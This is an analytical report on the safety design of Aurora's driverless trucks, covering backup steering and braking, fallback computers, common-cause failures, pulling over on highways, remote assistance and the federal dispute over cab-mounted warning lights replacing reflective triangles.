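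The truck maker has to supply some of this equipment because manufacturers design ordinary trucks around a driver. Aurora's *Volvo’s first commercial autonomous truck for the U.S. highway market* (2021) explains that when part of an ordinary truck fails, the driver can manually bring the truck to a safe state. A driverless truck needs a second brake system that takes over if the first fails. Aurora cannot provide this with software alone, because the brakes, steering and wiring are part of the truck. The self-driving system also needs access to wheel speeds, turn signals and hazard lights.

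The same post names propulsion as a core system that needs redundancy, but neither of Aurora's 2025 lists includes it. The lists may be incomplete, or Aurora may have decided that a second means of propulsion was unnecessary. A truck without a working engine can coast to the shoulder as long as its steering and brakes still have stored energy.

Other truck makers have described similar needs. FreightWaves' *PACCAR and Aurora to build autonomous trucks* reports that the demonstration trucks Aurora was using at the time of the agreement lacked the necessary redundancy. The next generation was to have duplicate steering and braking, and PACCAR software that would integrate with the Aurora Driver. Daimler designed redundant braking, steering, low-voltage power and network communications for its self-driving Freightliner, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Daimler's Redundant Chassis for Autonomous-Truck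 Operation* (2021). The overlap suggests broad industry agreement on which systems need a backup, but it does not show that any one company's backups work.

Aurora has changed how it installs this equipment. In 2021 it called retrofitting trucks individually "vastly inefficient and unreliable" and favored trucks from Volvo's own production line. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* reports that a manufacturing partner, Roush, now installs hardware and redundant systems in the second-generation trucks at a dedicated facility. A facility meant to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year can standardize and inspect the work far better than a workshop that modifies trucks one by one. But the installation still adds connections between the original truck and the new equipment, and an assembly error at any of them could cause a fault. Aurora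 completed its safety case process for the new truck and hardware before deployment but did not publish the evidence about these connections.

### If the main computer fails

With most of the faults described so far, the main computer can still plan a path to the shoulder. If that computer or its planning software fails, something else must detect the failure and stop the truck.

Aurora's 2025 report mentions a fault-tolerant controller only in a passage about starting its firmware securely. It does not explain when the controller takes over, which sensors it can use or where it gets a path to follow. In *Capability spotlight*, Aurora said that perception, motion planning and localization all continue to work when something breaks. If this claim covers the loss of a whole computer, the second computer must have at least a basic ability to perceive the road and plan a path.

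A later version of the hardware will include a separate fallback system. Continental (2024), a car-parts supplier, describes it as a specialized secondary computer that can take over if the primary system fails. On its partnership page, Continental says the fallback should be able to keep driving until the truck reaches a safe position. Continental planned to start production in 2027, so the trucks launched in 2025 could not have relied on the production version.

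Aurora's patents describe possible handovers in more detail, although a patent shows a design that a company considered, not one that it installed. *Control system interface for autonomous vehicle* (2022) and a related application by Gunaratne (2022), in *Control System for Autonomous Vehicle*, place two processing units between the planning computer and the truck's internal network. The handover works as follows:

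1. The planning computer sends the same trajectory to both units at the same time.
2. Each unit independently converts the trajectory into steering, braking and acceleration commands.
3. A fault detection module monitors the primary unit. Signs of a fault include a missing trajectory, missing motion-sensor data and a command that had no effect on the truck. The module can also use a watchdog timer, which raises an alarm if the unit fails to send a regular signal.
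4. If the module detects a fault, it blocks the primary unit's commands and the secondary unit controls the truck.

In one version, the secondary unit keeps control until someone restarts the equipment. This prevents control from switching back and forth if the primary unit fails intermittently.

If the planning computer fails, the interface can send commands to stop the truck or steer it to the roadside. The patent does not fully explain how the interface would choose a safe path without the planning computer. It also says that a separate backup control system for the whole vehicle "may be omitted", so the patent does not prove that Aurora's trucks have one.

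Another patent, *Autonomous vehicle operated with safety augmentation* (Ho and Zych, 2024), describes a possible solution in which the vehicle calculates a failsafe trajectory while following its primary one. If the planner then failed, the truck could already have a path to follow. But that path would soon become outdated. Braking gently from 65 miles per hour at 2 meters per second squared takes about 15 seconds and 210 meters. Another vehicle could enter the path in that time, so the backup would still need a way to detect obstacles.

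### Kodiak's fallback

Kodiak AI (formerly Kodiak Robotics), a competitor, has published a clearer account of this handover. It publicly demonstrated a fallback system in which the truck pulled itself over after a fault. Cannon reports in *Kodiak Robotics clears significant 'driverless' hurdle with fallback system demo* that the software produces two plans ten times a second, one for normal driving and one for a fallback. It executes the fallback if any of more than 1,000 safety-critical processes and components does not perform as expected. These include oil levels, tire pressure, sensors and software processes. Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, said that a minor fault might send the truck to the next exit and a major one might make it stop right away.

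Kodiak AI runs its steering and braking control software on a separate safety computer, the Actuation Control Engine (ACE). The ACE can execute a fallback without input from the main computer, and does so automatically if their connection fails. Treating loss of contact as a fault is sound because a crashed main computer cannot report its own crash. Kodiak's fourth-generation trucks have two ACE units in case one fails.

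Kodiak's planner continually updates the fallback plan for traffic and obstacles, but it is unclear whether the ACE can do so after the main computer stops. If it cannot, the truck must finish the maneuver with its last plan. At the time of the demonstration, the truck could pull over only from the left lane to the left side or from the right lane to the right side.

The figure of 1,000 components also doesn't measure safety, because a system could monitor that many and still miss the one that fails most often. To compare Kodiak with Aurora, an outsider would need to know what share of dangerous faults each system detects and how quickly. Kodiak's account is better evidence mainly because it explains what starts the handover and which computer carries it out.

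### The chance that both backups fail together

Aurora sees only "a very small risk" that a single cause will disable both a system and its backup. It does not quantify that risk, but a simple calculation shows how much shared causes matter.

If a truck has two steering channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail during a one-hour trip is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million. These figures are illustrative, because Aurora has published no failure rates.

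Now suppose that 5% of failures have a cause that disables both channels. Engineers call this share the beta factor, β, and call such an event a common-cause failure. If *q* is the chance that one channel fails during the trip, the chance of losing both is approximately

β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers independent failures. With β at 5%, the result is about 5 in a million, or 500 times the figure for independent failures:

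| Share of failures with a common cause | Trips in which both channels fail, per million |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 |
| 1% | about 1 |
| 5% | about 5 |
| 10% | about 10 |

A risk of five in a million per trip adds up across a large fleet. Two hundred trucks running 20 hours a day would drive about 1.5 million hours a year. They would lose both channels about seven times a year if β were 5%, compared with about once in 70 years if all failures were independent. Adding an identical third channel would barely help if the shared causes disabled all three.

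Aurora said in its 2022 report that the Aurora Driver could fail completely only if two independent failures occurred at roughly the same time. This claim is too strong, because a single shared cause could also lead to complete failure. Aurora at least acknowledged that possibility in its 2025 statement.

Software can be a shared cause of failure in redundant units. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after its main and backup guidance units, which ran the same software, failed within a tenth of a second of each other. The backup worked as its designers intended, but both units tried to store a number that was too large for the space allotted to it.

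Aurora's patent includes the option of giving the secondary unit an independent code base to reduce this risk. This should help, but separately written programs can still share mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students write 27 versions of a program from the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases much more often than chance would predict, partly because some parts of the problem were difficult for everyone.

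Physical separation helps prevent a single event, such as a fire, a collision or a leak, from disabling redundant components together. Aurora says it separates and isolates redundant components, and Volvo places its two power sources in different parts of the truck. Continental says dual engineering of the main and fallback systems should make them less vulnerable to single points of failure.

A backup can also use a different physical method. Klomp and Jonasson, in *Trends in vehicle motion control for automated driving on public roads*, discuss steering a vehicle by braking the wheels on one side harder than those on the other. This method would still be available if the same defect disabled both steering motors. However, it would make the truck more dependent on its brakes, and engineers would have to show that it works safely with a trailer attached.

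Even without a shared cause, a backup may have failed long before the truck needs it. If a backup channel failed on average once in 10,000 hours and was checked only every 1,000 hours, it would be out of order about 5% of the time. That would add about as much risk as a 5% beta factor. Aurora therefore needs health checks on idle backups as well as active equipment, and tests that switch control to the backups.

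Aurora may have done all this analysis privately. If it published its beta factors, the causes it considered and the time between checks of each backup, outsiders could judge whether "very small" is accurate.

### Working parts that give wrong answers

Health checks are good at detecting parts that stop, overheat or send no data. They are much less reliable when a part appears to work but produces wrong data. If a bump turns a lidar half a degree out of line, the lidar still has power and sends clear data on time, but it places a car 450 meters ahead almost 4 meters to one side of its true position, about the width of a lane.

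Aurora's functional safety process covers calibration failures, and a truck can detect some of them by comparing sensor readings. If lidar and radar place the same car in different lanes, at least one must be wrong. The disagreement alone does not show which, and the truck may have to slow down or stop without identifying the faulty sensor. Aurora's safety reports do not explain how the fault management system resolves such conflicts.

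A watchdog timer has a similar limitation. It can confirm that the planning computer sent a trajectory on time, but a trajectory leading into a parked car would also pass. In the design Aurora patented, both processing units would receive this trajectory and could convert it correctly into steering commands. Comparing their outputs would not reveal the error, because it occurred before either unit received the data.

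Machine-learned perception can produce errors of this kind without any physical damage, for example by misclassifying a strip of tire tread as a plastic bag.

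## Design evidence on stopping a heavy truck on a highway

Once the Fault Management System has ruled out normal driving, the truck has to reach a place where it can safely stop. It can continue at reduced speed, drive to a preferred pullover, stop on the shoulder or stop in its lane. Aurora has publicly described all the responses except stopping in the lane. It explains where the truck should try to go, but its descriptions include few of the numbers an outsider would need to judge that choice.

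### From slowing down to stopping in the lane

Slowing down is a suitable response to a fault that shortens the sensors' range but leaves the steering and brakes intact. Aurora's figures, which have FirstLight detecting an object at 450 meters, nearly nine seconds earlier than conventional lidar, imply that conventional lidar detects it at roughly 190 meters. A truck that had lost FirstLight and needed one second to react would have to slow to about 50 miles per hour to brake gently for a stationary object at that distance. Cameras and radar could allow a higher speed. But driving slowly is also dangerous on a road where other vehicles travel at 75 miles per hour, because drivers behind may misjudge how quickly they are closing in.

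If the truck has to stop, Aurora prefers that it leave the highway first. In its 2025 report, the company describes "preferred pullovers", designated stopping places on frontage roads, the local roads that run alongside many highways. Aurora expects a stop there to carry less risk of a collision, obstruct less traffic and make recovery easier. The chapter on faults in Aurora's 2022 self-assessment gave only the shoulder as an example of a place to stop, so the company may have added preferred pullovers later.

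Aurora has not published the number of these places or the distance between them. If there were one every four miles, a truck that developed a fault at a random point would have to drive two miles on average. Texas has unusually many frontage roads, so suitable places may be harder to find on the part of the Phoenix route that crosses New Mexico and Arizona. The truck must also take an exit ramp and perhaps get through an intersection to reach one, which demands more of its sensors than moving onto the shoulder.

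The shoulder is closer but leaves little room. Federal law allows trucks to be 8.5 feet wide, and the right shoulder of an interstate is typically 10 feet wide. A truck centered on the shoulder would have about nine inches on each side. Many bridges and work zones have narrower shoulders or none.

Stopping in the lane is the most dangerous outcome. A car at 75 miles per hour covers 150 meters in 4.5 seconds, so an inattentive driver has little time to notice that the truck ahead is stationary. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on what a vehicle should do after such a stop, notes that engineers usually consider a stop in a motorway lane unsafe. It recommends that the vehicle rejoin traffic or try to reach the shoulder, but warns that a damaged vehicle could swerve into the left lane during the attempt and end up in even more danger.

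The chapter on faults in Aurora's 2025 report doesn't mention stopping in a traffic lane, though no design can rule it out. A truck could lose propulsion in heavy traffic, or develop a serious fault on a long bridge without a shoulder. In The Drive's *This Driverless Semi-Truck Parks Itself If Systems Fail*, Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, explained that where there is no shoulder, his company's trucks pull over as far as they can while avoiding obstacles. If a truck cannot pull over at all, it turns on its hazard lights and keeps looking for another way off the road. His explanation doesn't cover what happens if the truck cannot keep moving.

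A stopped vehicle can also endanger people who never come near it. Tandon and colleagues (2026) analyzed publicly documented incidents with autonomous vehicles in cities and found that those that stopped when uncertain could obstruct traffic and interfere with emergency services. The problem could be worse on a highway with few exits, where a stopped truck might block the lane or shoulder that an ambulance needs.

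### How far the truck travels while stopping

A vehicle braking from speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a* and a time of *v*/*a*. The table applies these formulas to a firm stop at 3 meters per second squared and a gentle one at 1.5. The last column adds five seconds at constant speed for moving onto the shoulder before braking.

| Speed | Deceleration | Braking time | Braking distance | Distance with lane change |
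|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 mph (29 m/s) | 3 m/s² | 10 s | 141 m | 286 m |
| 65 mph (29 m/s) | 1.5 m/s² | 19 s | 281 m | 427 m |
| 45 mph (20 m/s) | 3 m/s² | 7 s | 67 m | 168 m |
| 45 mph (20 m/s) | 1.5 m/s² | 13 s | 135 m | 236 m |

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 121 requires most new tractors, when loaded, to stop from 60 miles per hour within 250 feet (76 meters). That is an average deceleration of about 4.7 meters per second squared, which would stop the truck from 65 miles per hour in about 89 meters. Manufacturers meet the requirement on a dry test surface with working brakes. A wet road, worn tires or a brake fault would lengthen the stop. Braking as hard as possible also gives drivers behind less time to react, so it makes sense only if the truck would otherwise hit something.

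A truck at 65 miles per hour covers FirstLight's 450-meter range in about 15 seconds. If an object blocks the truck's own lane, a gentle stop leaves nearly six seconds to recognize the object before braking. A gentle stop on the shoulder needs almost the whole range, because the truck must find about 430 meters of clear road and shoulder before committing to the stop. Slowing to 45 miles per hour first reduces that distance to about 240 meters, which is a good reason to slow down early, especially if the fault has affected a long-range sensor. Aurora gives a range of up to a kilometer for its second-generation trucks. This would help on a straight, open road, but hills, curves and other trucks can still hide the shoulder.

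### How the planner finds a path to a stop

As long as the normal motion planner still works, it also generates the fallback trajectory, the path the truck follows to a stop. In Aurora's 2022 lidar test, the truck turned on its hazard lights, slowed down and looked for a safe place with a wide enough shoulder, then moved over and stopped.

To stop on the shoulder, the planner needs to know where the shoulder is wide enough and whether another vehicle or debris occupies it. It also needs the truck's position, a view of traffic beside and behind the trailer, and steering and brakes that respond as expected. A fault can remove any of this information or impair the steering or brakes.

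In the lidar test, the truck looked for a stopping place only after the fault. An older version of Ho and Zych's patent on failsafe trajectories describes a vehicle that does this before a fault. The vehicle uses its sensor data to identify a place along or near its route where it could stop, and calculates the failsafe trajectory to that place. Aurora's trucks may or may not use this design.

Planning a response in advance matters most if the fault could disable the planner. In *Fallback*, an article for Kodiak, Duvallet argues that it is too late to work out a response once something is damaged. Duvallet also rejects simple reactions such as blindly applying the brakes or pulling over at random. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) similarly excludes maneuvers performed without analyzing the surroundings from the term "minimal risk maneuver".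 A vehicle that pulls over blindly could reach a safe place only by luck.

*Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (2024) describes a hydraulic and mechanical system that can brake a vehicle to a halt after its electronics fail completely. While the electronics still work, they regularly adjust a valve that sets how hard the vehicle would brake, so the setting suits the situation at the last update. Because the failure could come at any moment before the next update, the software has to account for a range of stopping points. At 65 miles per hour, these points would spread over about 3 meters with ten updates a second and about 29 meters with one.

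Such a system could stop a truck that had lost every computer, but if the system only brakes, the truck would probably stop in its lane or drift out of it. Aurora has not described a comparable last resort. In 2025 it told Land Line, a magazine for truckers, that it had validated its trucks' ability to pull over safely with evidence in its safety case, but it has not published that evidence. Its public demonstrations show that the maneuver is possible. *Prioritizing Safety* (Beuse, 2024) describes one on a test track in Pittsburgh, where a driverless truck stopped on the shoulder after a tire blowout.

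### If the fault clears

If a fault clears while the truck is driving to a preferred pullover, the truck continues on its route. If the fault clears after the truck has stopped, a remote assistance specialist must approve the truck's return to the road. Aurora's 2025 report mentions no such approval for a truck that is still moving.

This difference is reasonable for a brief problem, such as mud that the washers have removed from a lens, but riskier for an intermittent fault. A loose connector might fail, recover as the truck approaches an exit, and fail again a mile beyond it, when the next preferred pullover is farther away. Engineers can reduce this risk by requiring a health check to stay normal for some time before clearing the fault, or by treating a repeated fault as permanent. Aurora has not published its rule for deciding that a fault has cleared.

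Returning to the highway from the shoulder is difficult because a loaded truck accelerates slowly. In mid-2022, a human operator still merged the truck back into traffic after a fault test. That December, Aurora's *Countdown to Feature Complete* (2022) announced that the truck could merge by itself, waiting for a gap that gave it enough time and space.

A loaded truck stopped on the shoulder can need a lot of space to merge back into traffic. At an average acceleration of 0.4 meters per second squared, it would take about 73 seconds to reach 65 miles per hour. If it pulled directly into the lane from a standstill, a car approaching at a steady 70 miles per hour would have to be about 1.2 kilometers behind to avoid catching up in that time. If the truck first reached 40 miles per hour on the shoulder, the gap could shrink to about 220 meters, but the truck would need 400 meters of clear shoulder.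 In heavy traffic, or with an obstacle ahead on the shoulder, waiting for help may be safer than merging.

Not all developers allow a stopped truck to resume driving autonomously. Bot Auto, another driverless truck developer, tells first responders that its truck deactivates autonomy when it reaches a minimal risk condition and cannot re-enter autonomous mode. This assures a police officer or mechanic standing beside the truck that it will not drive itself away, but it may prolong a stop after the fault has cleared. Aurora's trucks immobilize themselves after a collision and signal this with their lights. People who approach a truck that stopped for another reason also need to know that it will not move.

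### What remote staff may do

Remote assistance specialists can clear a truck to leave the shoulder, but they cannot drive it onto the shoulder. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, a letter to Senator Edward Markey, that the Aurora Driver acts on a specialist's suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. The specialists work 12-hour shifts in Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh.

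Aurora also requires that a truck remain safe if nobody responds to its request for help. In that case the truck would perform a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. The requirement is sound because a highway emergency can develop faster than a person can understand it from a screen, and the network may fail at the same time. But it means the truck must be able to reach the shoulder without human help.

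Aurora could have allowed remote driving as a backup. Tesla told Senator Edward J. Markey that its staff can take control of a vehicle and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Such a system might move a truck out of a live lane before a recovery crew arrived, but it would add a route for attackers and depend on a fast connection. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, cites research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A truck at 65 miles per hour travels almost 9 meters in that time. Aurora's refusal to allow remote driving is therefore easier to defend at highway speed than at walking pace.

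The Senate report found that none of the seven companies Markey questioned would disclose how often remote staff intervene. Aurora also gave no figures for average or worst-case delay. Interiano argues that delay is unimportant because the truck drives safely without advice. That argument applies before the truck stops, but once it has stopped, a slow response could leave it beside fast traffic for longer.

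Markey's office also questions every company's assurance that its automated vehicles will always reject dangerous advice. It cites a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the car prompted a remote agent in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, though there was no crash.

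The case shows a limit on the truck's ability to reject bad advice. If a specialist instructs the truck to merge into an occupied lane, it can check the instruction against its sensor data and reject it. But when the truck requests help because its software cannot resolve a situation, it has much less basis for rejecting a wrong answer. The same problem could arise when a specialist clears a truck to drive after a fault. A failed health check might still keep the truck from leaving, but if the damaged part has no sensor, the specialist's mistake could put the truck back on the highway.

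### Driving on or stopping at once

A preferred pullover is safer to stand in than a shoulder, but the truck has to keep driving with a fault to get there. Driving two miles at 45 miles per hour takes 160 seconds. Let *p* be the chance per second of a crash during that drive and *C* the average harm from such a crash. Let *q* be the chance per second that another vehicle hits the truck on the shoulder, *K* the average harm from that, and *T* the number of seconds the truck would spend there. Driving on is safer if:

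160 × *p* × *C* < *T* × *q* × *K*

This leaves out the risk on the frontage road and assumes that the truck can reach the shoulder safely at once. If recovery would take two hours, *T* is 7,200 and the truck should drive on unless its expected harm per second of driving is more than 45 times that of standing on the shoulder. If a crew could arrive in 20 minutes, the threshold would fall to 7.5 times. A truck with a small loss of sensor range would probably stay below both thresholds, but one with a leak in the air supply to its brakes might exceed both, because *p* could rise quickly during the drive.

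Aurora's rule of driving to a preferred pullover "if possible" implies that it considers this less risky for many faults. To check that judgment, an outsider would need *p* for each important fault, including the chance that a second fault follows during the drive. Simulation and tests with deliberate faults could provide estimates. Aurora's records could show how long its trucks usually wait for recovery.

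Crash records would help with *q* and *K*. NHTSA's Fatality Analysis Reporting System covers fatal crashes, and its Crash Report Sampling System covers a sample of crashes reported to police. Analysts could search both for heavy trucks struck while stopped on highway shoulders. To get a rate, they would have to divide the number of strikes by the hours trucks spend on shoulders, which crash reports do not record. Trucking companies could estimate those hours from the location data their vehicles already collect.

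Even a good national rate would need adjustment, because the danger of stopping on a straight, empty road at noon is very different from the danger of stopping beyond a curve at night. Human drivers can also put out warning devices behind the truck, so a rate based on their stops may not apply to driverless trucks. With no driver in the cab, a crash may injure fewer people in the truck, but people in a car that hits a loaded trailer are still in great danger, as are any technicians working beside the trailer.

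### What counts as a minimal risk condition

Engineers need a shared definition of a successful stop to judge whether a truck made one. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar of automated driving, argues in an article for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society that the usual definition of a minimal risk condition is ambiguous. SAE's standard J3016 uses the term for the state a vehicle reaches when it cannot or should not finish a trip. Under the standard, this state varies with the failure and the circumstances, so a stop in an active lane could qualify if a damaged system could do no better.

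Smith proposes separating the condition a system can attain from the condition people should expect. The attainable condition accounts for every limitation, including those of the automated driving system. The expected condition allows for problems with the rest of the vehicle or the road, but not for weaknesses in the automated system. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane may be both the best attainable result and all people should expect. If a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, the system may also have to stop in the lane, but Smith counts this stop as a failure of the automated system because the vehicle could still have reached the shoulder.

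Without this distinction, a Level 4 system could meet the standard by definition, because any stop it was capable of making would count, even if it could never leave its lane. The difference between Level 3 and Level 4 would then disappear, because a Level 3 system may also stop in its lane if the human driver does not respond.

Aurora's wording has the same weakness. In its 2025 report, Aurora defines a minimal risk condition as the end state reached by "a minimal risk maneuver or other fault response", so a truck stopped in the left lane after such a response would qualify. Aurora defines the maneuver more strictly, requiring an attempt to reach a reasonably low-risk state and giving the shoulder as an example. But the attempt can fail, and Aurora also states that a truck that has executed the maneuver will have achieved the condition. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Aurora describes the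 condition as outside the flow of traffic, which is much closer to Smith's expected condition.

The difference could change the meaning of Aurora's safety statistics. Suppose the company reported that its trucks reached a minimal risk condition after 100% of serious faults. Under the broad definition, this would mean only that every truck stopped, whereas under Smith's it would mean that every truck left the travel lanes unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevented it. Aurora's safety case includes separate claims that the maneuver is reasonably low in risk, even with a fault present. An assessor could use these to reject a lane stop, but the published claims include no criteria for when such a stop would be acceptable.

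Smith concedes that the automated system is hard to separate from the rest of the vehicle, and gives the brake actuator as an example. The boundary is even less clear on Aurora's trucks, where the truck maker supplies backup steering and brakes specifically for driverless operation. If both steering channels fail and the truck stops in its lane, Aurora could attribute the stop to the vehicle, while a critic could attribute it to the self-driving system.

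Smith's earlier suggestion to rank stopping places avoids much of this dispute. Aurora could report how many of its unplanned stops ended on a frontage road, a wide shoulder, a narrow shoulder or in a travel lane, and give the cause of each stop in a travel lane.

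## Evidence from the dispute over warning lights for stopped trucks

The safety of a truck stopped on the shoulder depends largely on whether approaching drivers notice it. Federal rules require the truck's driver to set out reflective triangles or flares, but a driverless truck has nobody to do this. Aurora spent more than three years trying to persuade the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) to accept flashing lights on the cab instead. Unlike most of Aurora's safety case, this argument took place in public. Aurora had to submit its evidence, and opponents and the agency criticized that evidence in writing.

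### The triangle rule

Section 392.22 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Emergency signals; stopped commercial motor vehicles* (2002), applies whenever a commercial truck stops on a highway or its shoulder for any reason other than a necessary traffic stop. The driver must turn on the hazard flashers immediately and set out three warning devices within 10 minutes.

On an ordinary two-way road, one device goes about 10 feet from the truck on the traffic side, one 100 feet behind it and one 100 feet ahead. On a divided highway, all three go on the side of approaching traffic, at about 10, 100 and 200 feet. If a curve, hilltop or other obstruction within 500 feet hides the truck, the driver must put a device 100 to 500 feet away in that direction.

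### The request for an exemption

FMCSA (2023) announced on March 3, 2023, that Aurora and Waymo, a driverless taxi company that was then also developing trucks, had applied for a five-year exemption. They proposed amber lights high on the cab, with at least one facing backward on each side and one facing forward. The lights would flash at a different rate from the hazard flashers. The companies also asked FMCSA to permit "any configuration of similar effectiveness" and to exempt every operator of Level 4 trucks.

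FMCSA received 51 comments and summarized them in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024), its notice denying the request. Twenty-five supported the exemption, 25 expressed concerns and one was neutral. Supporters included truck makers, freight companies and Aurora's competitors. Several argued that walking along a highway with warning triangles is dangerous for human drivers too.

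### What the two studies measured

Aurora and Waymo supported their application with two studies from 2022. For Waymo, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute had 48 people drive on a closed test track, half by day and half at night. The drivers encountered a truck stopped on the shoulder, in their lane, or on the shoulder after a curve. To compare warning lights to warning triangles, the researchers recorded whether drivers detected the truck, recognized it and responded appropriately.

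The lights did worst on the curve in daylight, where 9 of 12 drivers detected and recognized the truck, compared with 12 of 12 when it had triangles. FMCSA called this significantly worse, but the sample is too small to be conclusive. If the test used 24 separate drivers, and three of them would have missed the truck with either device, all three would end up in the group with lights by chance about 11% of the time. Still, a miss rate of three in 12 would be alarming on a real highway.

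The participants' opinions were also mixed. The researchers concluded that people preferred the lights for showing that a truck was stopped. But when asked which device was better for signaling a stopped truck, eight out of ten who answered chose triangles.

To test the devices in real traffic, Aurora parked a truck on the right shoulder of Interstate 45, the Texas highway between Dallas and Houston. Sensors on the truck recorded how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted. The drivers did not know about the study. Staff used the lights for eight minutes and then triangles for eight minutes. They repeated this on a straight section, a left curve, a right curve and beyond the crest of a hill, by day and at night, for a total of about 64 minutes with each device.

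Aurora reported that similar proportions of drivers responded to each device, at similar distances, and moved farther from the truck. Overall, the share responding was 2.75% higher with the lights. FMCSA replied that the share was lower with the lights in five of the eight scenarios. That count is weak evidence against the lights, because if the two devices were equally good, the lights would still do worse in at least five scenarios about 36% of the time. The overall advantage is also weak evidence, because it presumably came from only three scenarios.

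The study is weaker than its 7,000 vehicles suggest, because they cannot count as independent tests. They passed in about two hours, nearly one per second, so many drivers may have been reacting to the brake lights or lane change of the vehicle ahead.

Both studies also lack a baseline measurement of how drivers react to a stopped truck with no warning device, as a group representing vehicle lighting suppliers pointed out. A tractor-trailer is large, and drivers may have moved over simply because they saw it. If so, lights and triangles would score about the same even if neither had any effect.

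There is also little evidence on how early drivers notice the lights. Some drivers may have reacted before they came within range of Aurora's sensors, and neither study included photographs or video showing when the lights became visible. The lights are at the front of the truck, which on a 70-foot truck might put them 60 feet ahead of the trailer's rear. To get the same warning, drivers would have to see the lights from about 260 feet farther away than they would a triangle placed 200 feet behind the trailer.

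Neither report describes the weather, so the studies cannot be used to judge how well the lights work in fog or heavy rain. Neither study tested the lights on sharp curves. One curve in Aurora's study appeared to have a speed limit of 75 miles per hour, which suggests a gentle bend. People switched on the lights in both studies, so the results do not show how reliably a self-driving truck would switch them on.

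### Objections and the companies' replies

The Amalgamated Transit Union asked how the lights would work around a blind corner, on an overturned truck, or after a fire or electrical failure. The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions, defended the rule for curves and hills because oncoming traffic sometimes can't see cab lights there. A driver can carry a triangle back around the bend, which isn't possible with lights mounted on the truck.

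The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who own their vehicles, said the companies had not shown that the lights were as safe as triangles. The Truck Safety Coalition and two allied safety groups agreed and emphasized that there were no performance standards for automated trucks. Other commenters worried that the public would misunderstand the lights or become desensitized to them.

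Aurora and Waymo responded in two and a half pages in April 2023. They said that their studies had covered curves and a hill, and that the lights' height made them effective. They added that two separate power supplies could prevent a single electrical failure from disabling the lights, and that triangles can fail too. Their best argument was that the lights come on immediately, whereas a driver may take up to 10 minutes to set out triangles. At the traffic density in Aurora's study, about 550 vehicles would pass in that time.

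The companies submitted no new evidence with these replies, and FMCSA mentions no answer to the concern about desensitization. The Virginia researchers had acknowledged that drivers' unfamiliarity with the lights may have affected their behavior. An unusual flashing light may attract much less attention once a driver has seen it many times, and only a study of drivers who regularly encounter the lights could measure that change.

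### From refusal to waiver

FMCSA published its refusal on December 27, 2024. It found that the companies had not shown the lights would be at least as safe as the existing devices, especially if an unknown number of companies used loosely defined equipment across the country. It left open the possibility of a narrower request.

The refusal did not prohibit driverless trucks, but the triangle rule still applied when Aurora launched its service. A person in the cab, such as the observer Aurora later added at PACCAR's request, could set out the triangles. If no one was aboard, someone would have to reach the truck within 10 minutes to do it.

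Aurora sued FMCSA in 2025, according to CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company*. After the agency granted a temporary waiver that October, Aurora said it would seek to dismiss the case. A dismissal would mean no court ruling on the merits of the refusal.

FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) ran from October 10, 2025, to January 9, 2026. It required amber lights at least 100 inches above the ground, with a specified brightness and redundant power. The lights had to come on within 10 minutes and keep flashing until the truck moved or a crew recovered it. Trucks had to operate mainly on interstates and could not carry passengers or hazardous materials. Other companies could use the waiver by certifying that they met its conditions, as Kodiak did. FMCSA renewed the waiver three times, most recently for July 10 to October 9, 2026.

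In a letter to Aurora, FMCSA (2026) explained in April why it now allowed what it had previously refused:

| Objection in 2024 | Answer in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The exemption would cover unspecified companies | Each company must notify FMCSA and certify that it meets the conditions |
| The companies defined the lights too loosely | The waiver specifies their position, brightness and backup power |
| Curves and hills could hide the lights | Interstates have fewer sharp curves and crests |
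| Fewer drivers responded to the lights in five of eight scenarios | Curves and crests are less common on interstates, and the differences on straight roads were below 0.4% |
| FMCSA could not monitor safety adequately | Companies must report crashes, malfunctions and use of the lights |

The answers about companies and equipment are convincing. Limiting the trucks to interstates also brings them closer to the conditions that Aurora tested. That limit is less reassuring for the frontage roads where Aurora prefers its trucks to stop, because those roads may have tighter curves, although traffic there is usually slower.

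The letter does not resolve the lack of a baseline or of tests in bad weather. FMCSA argues that nobody has established how much triangles improve safety, so evidence that drivers respond similarly to the lights is enough. This is a reasonable way to apply the legal standard, which requires safety with the waiver to be at least as good as without it. But if triangles do little to protect a stopped truck, lights that only match them will also do little.

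### The evidence from a year of use

Aurora applied for its own five-year exemption in 2026. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), published on April 15, shows that Aurora relied on the same two studies and on its experience under the first waiver. During the three months of that waiver, 34 trucks traveled more than 500,000 miles, with their lights on for nearly 10 hours in total. Aurora knew of no malfunctions, and none of the trucks was involved in a collision while stopped with the lights on.

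The mileage provides little evidence about the lights, which matter only while a truck is stopped. Aurora's ten-hour record is too short to rule out a very high crash rate. Even if another vehicle hit a stopped truck once every four hours on average, about 8% of ten-hour periods would pass without a crash. The record is also too short to establish that the lights switch on reliably, since ten hours might include only a few long stops.

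More trucks would provide better evidence. Aurora told FMCSA that its fleet could grow to thousands of trucks over the following five years. If 1,000 trucks each drove 200,000 miles a year and used their lights at the same rate, the lights would be on for about 4,000 hours a year. The agency would also need comparable figures for trucks with triangles, because a crash count for the lights alone would not show which device works better.

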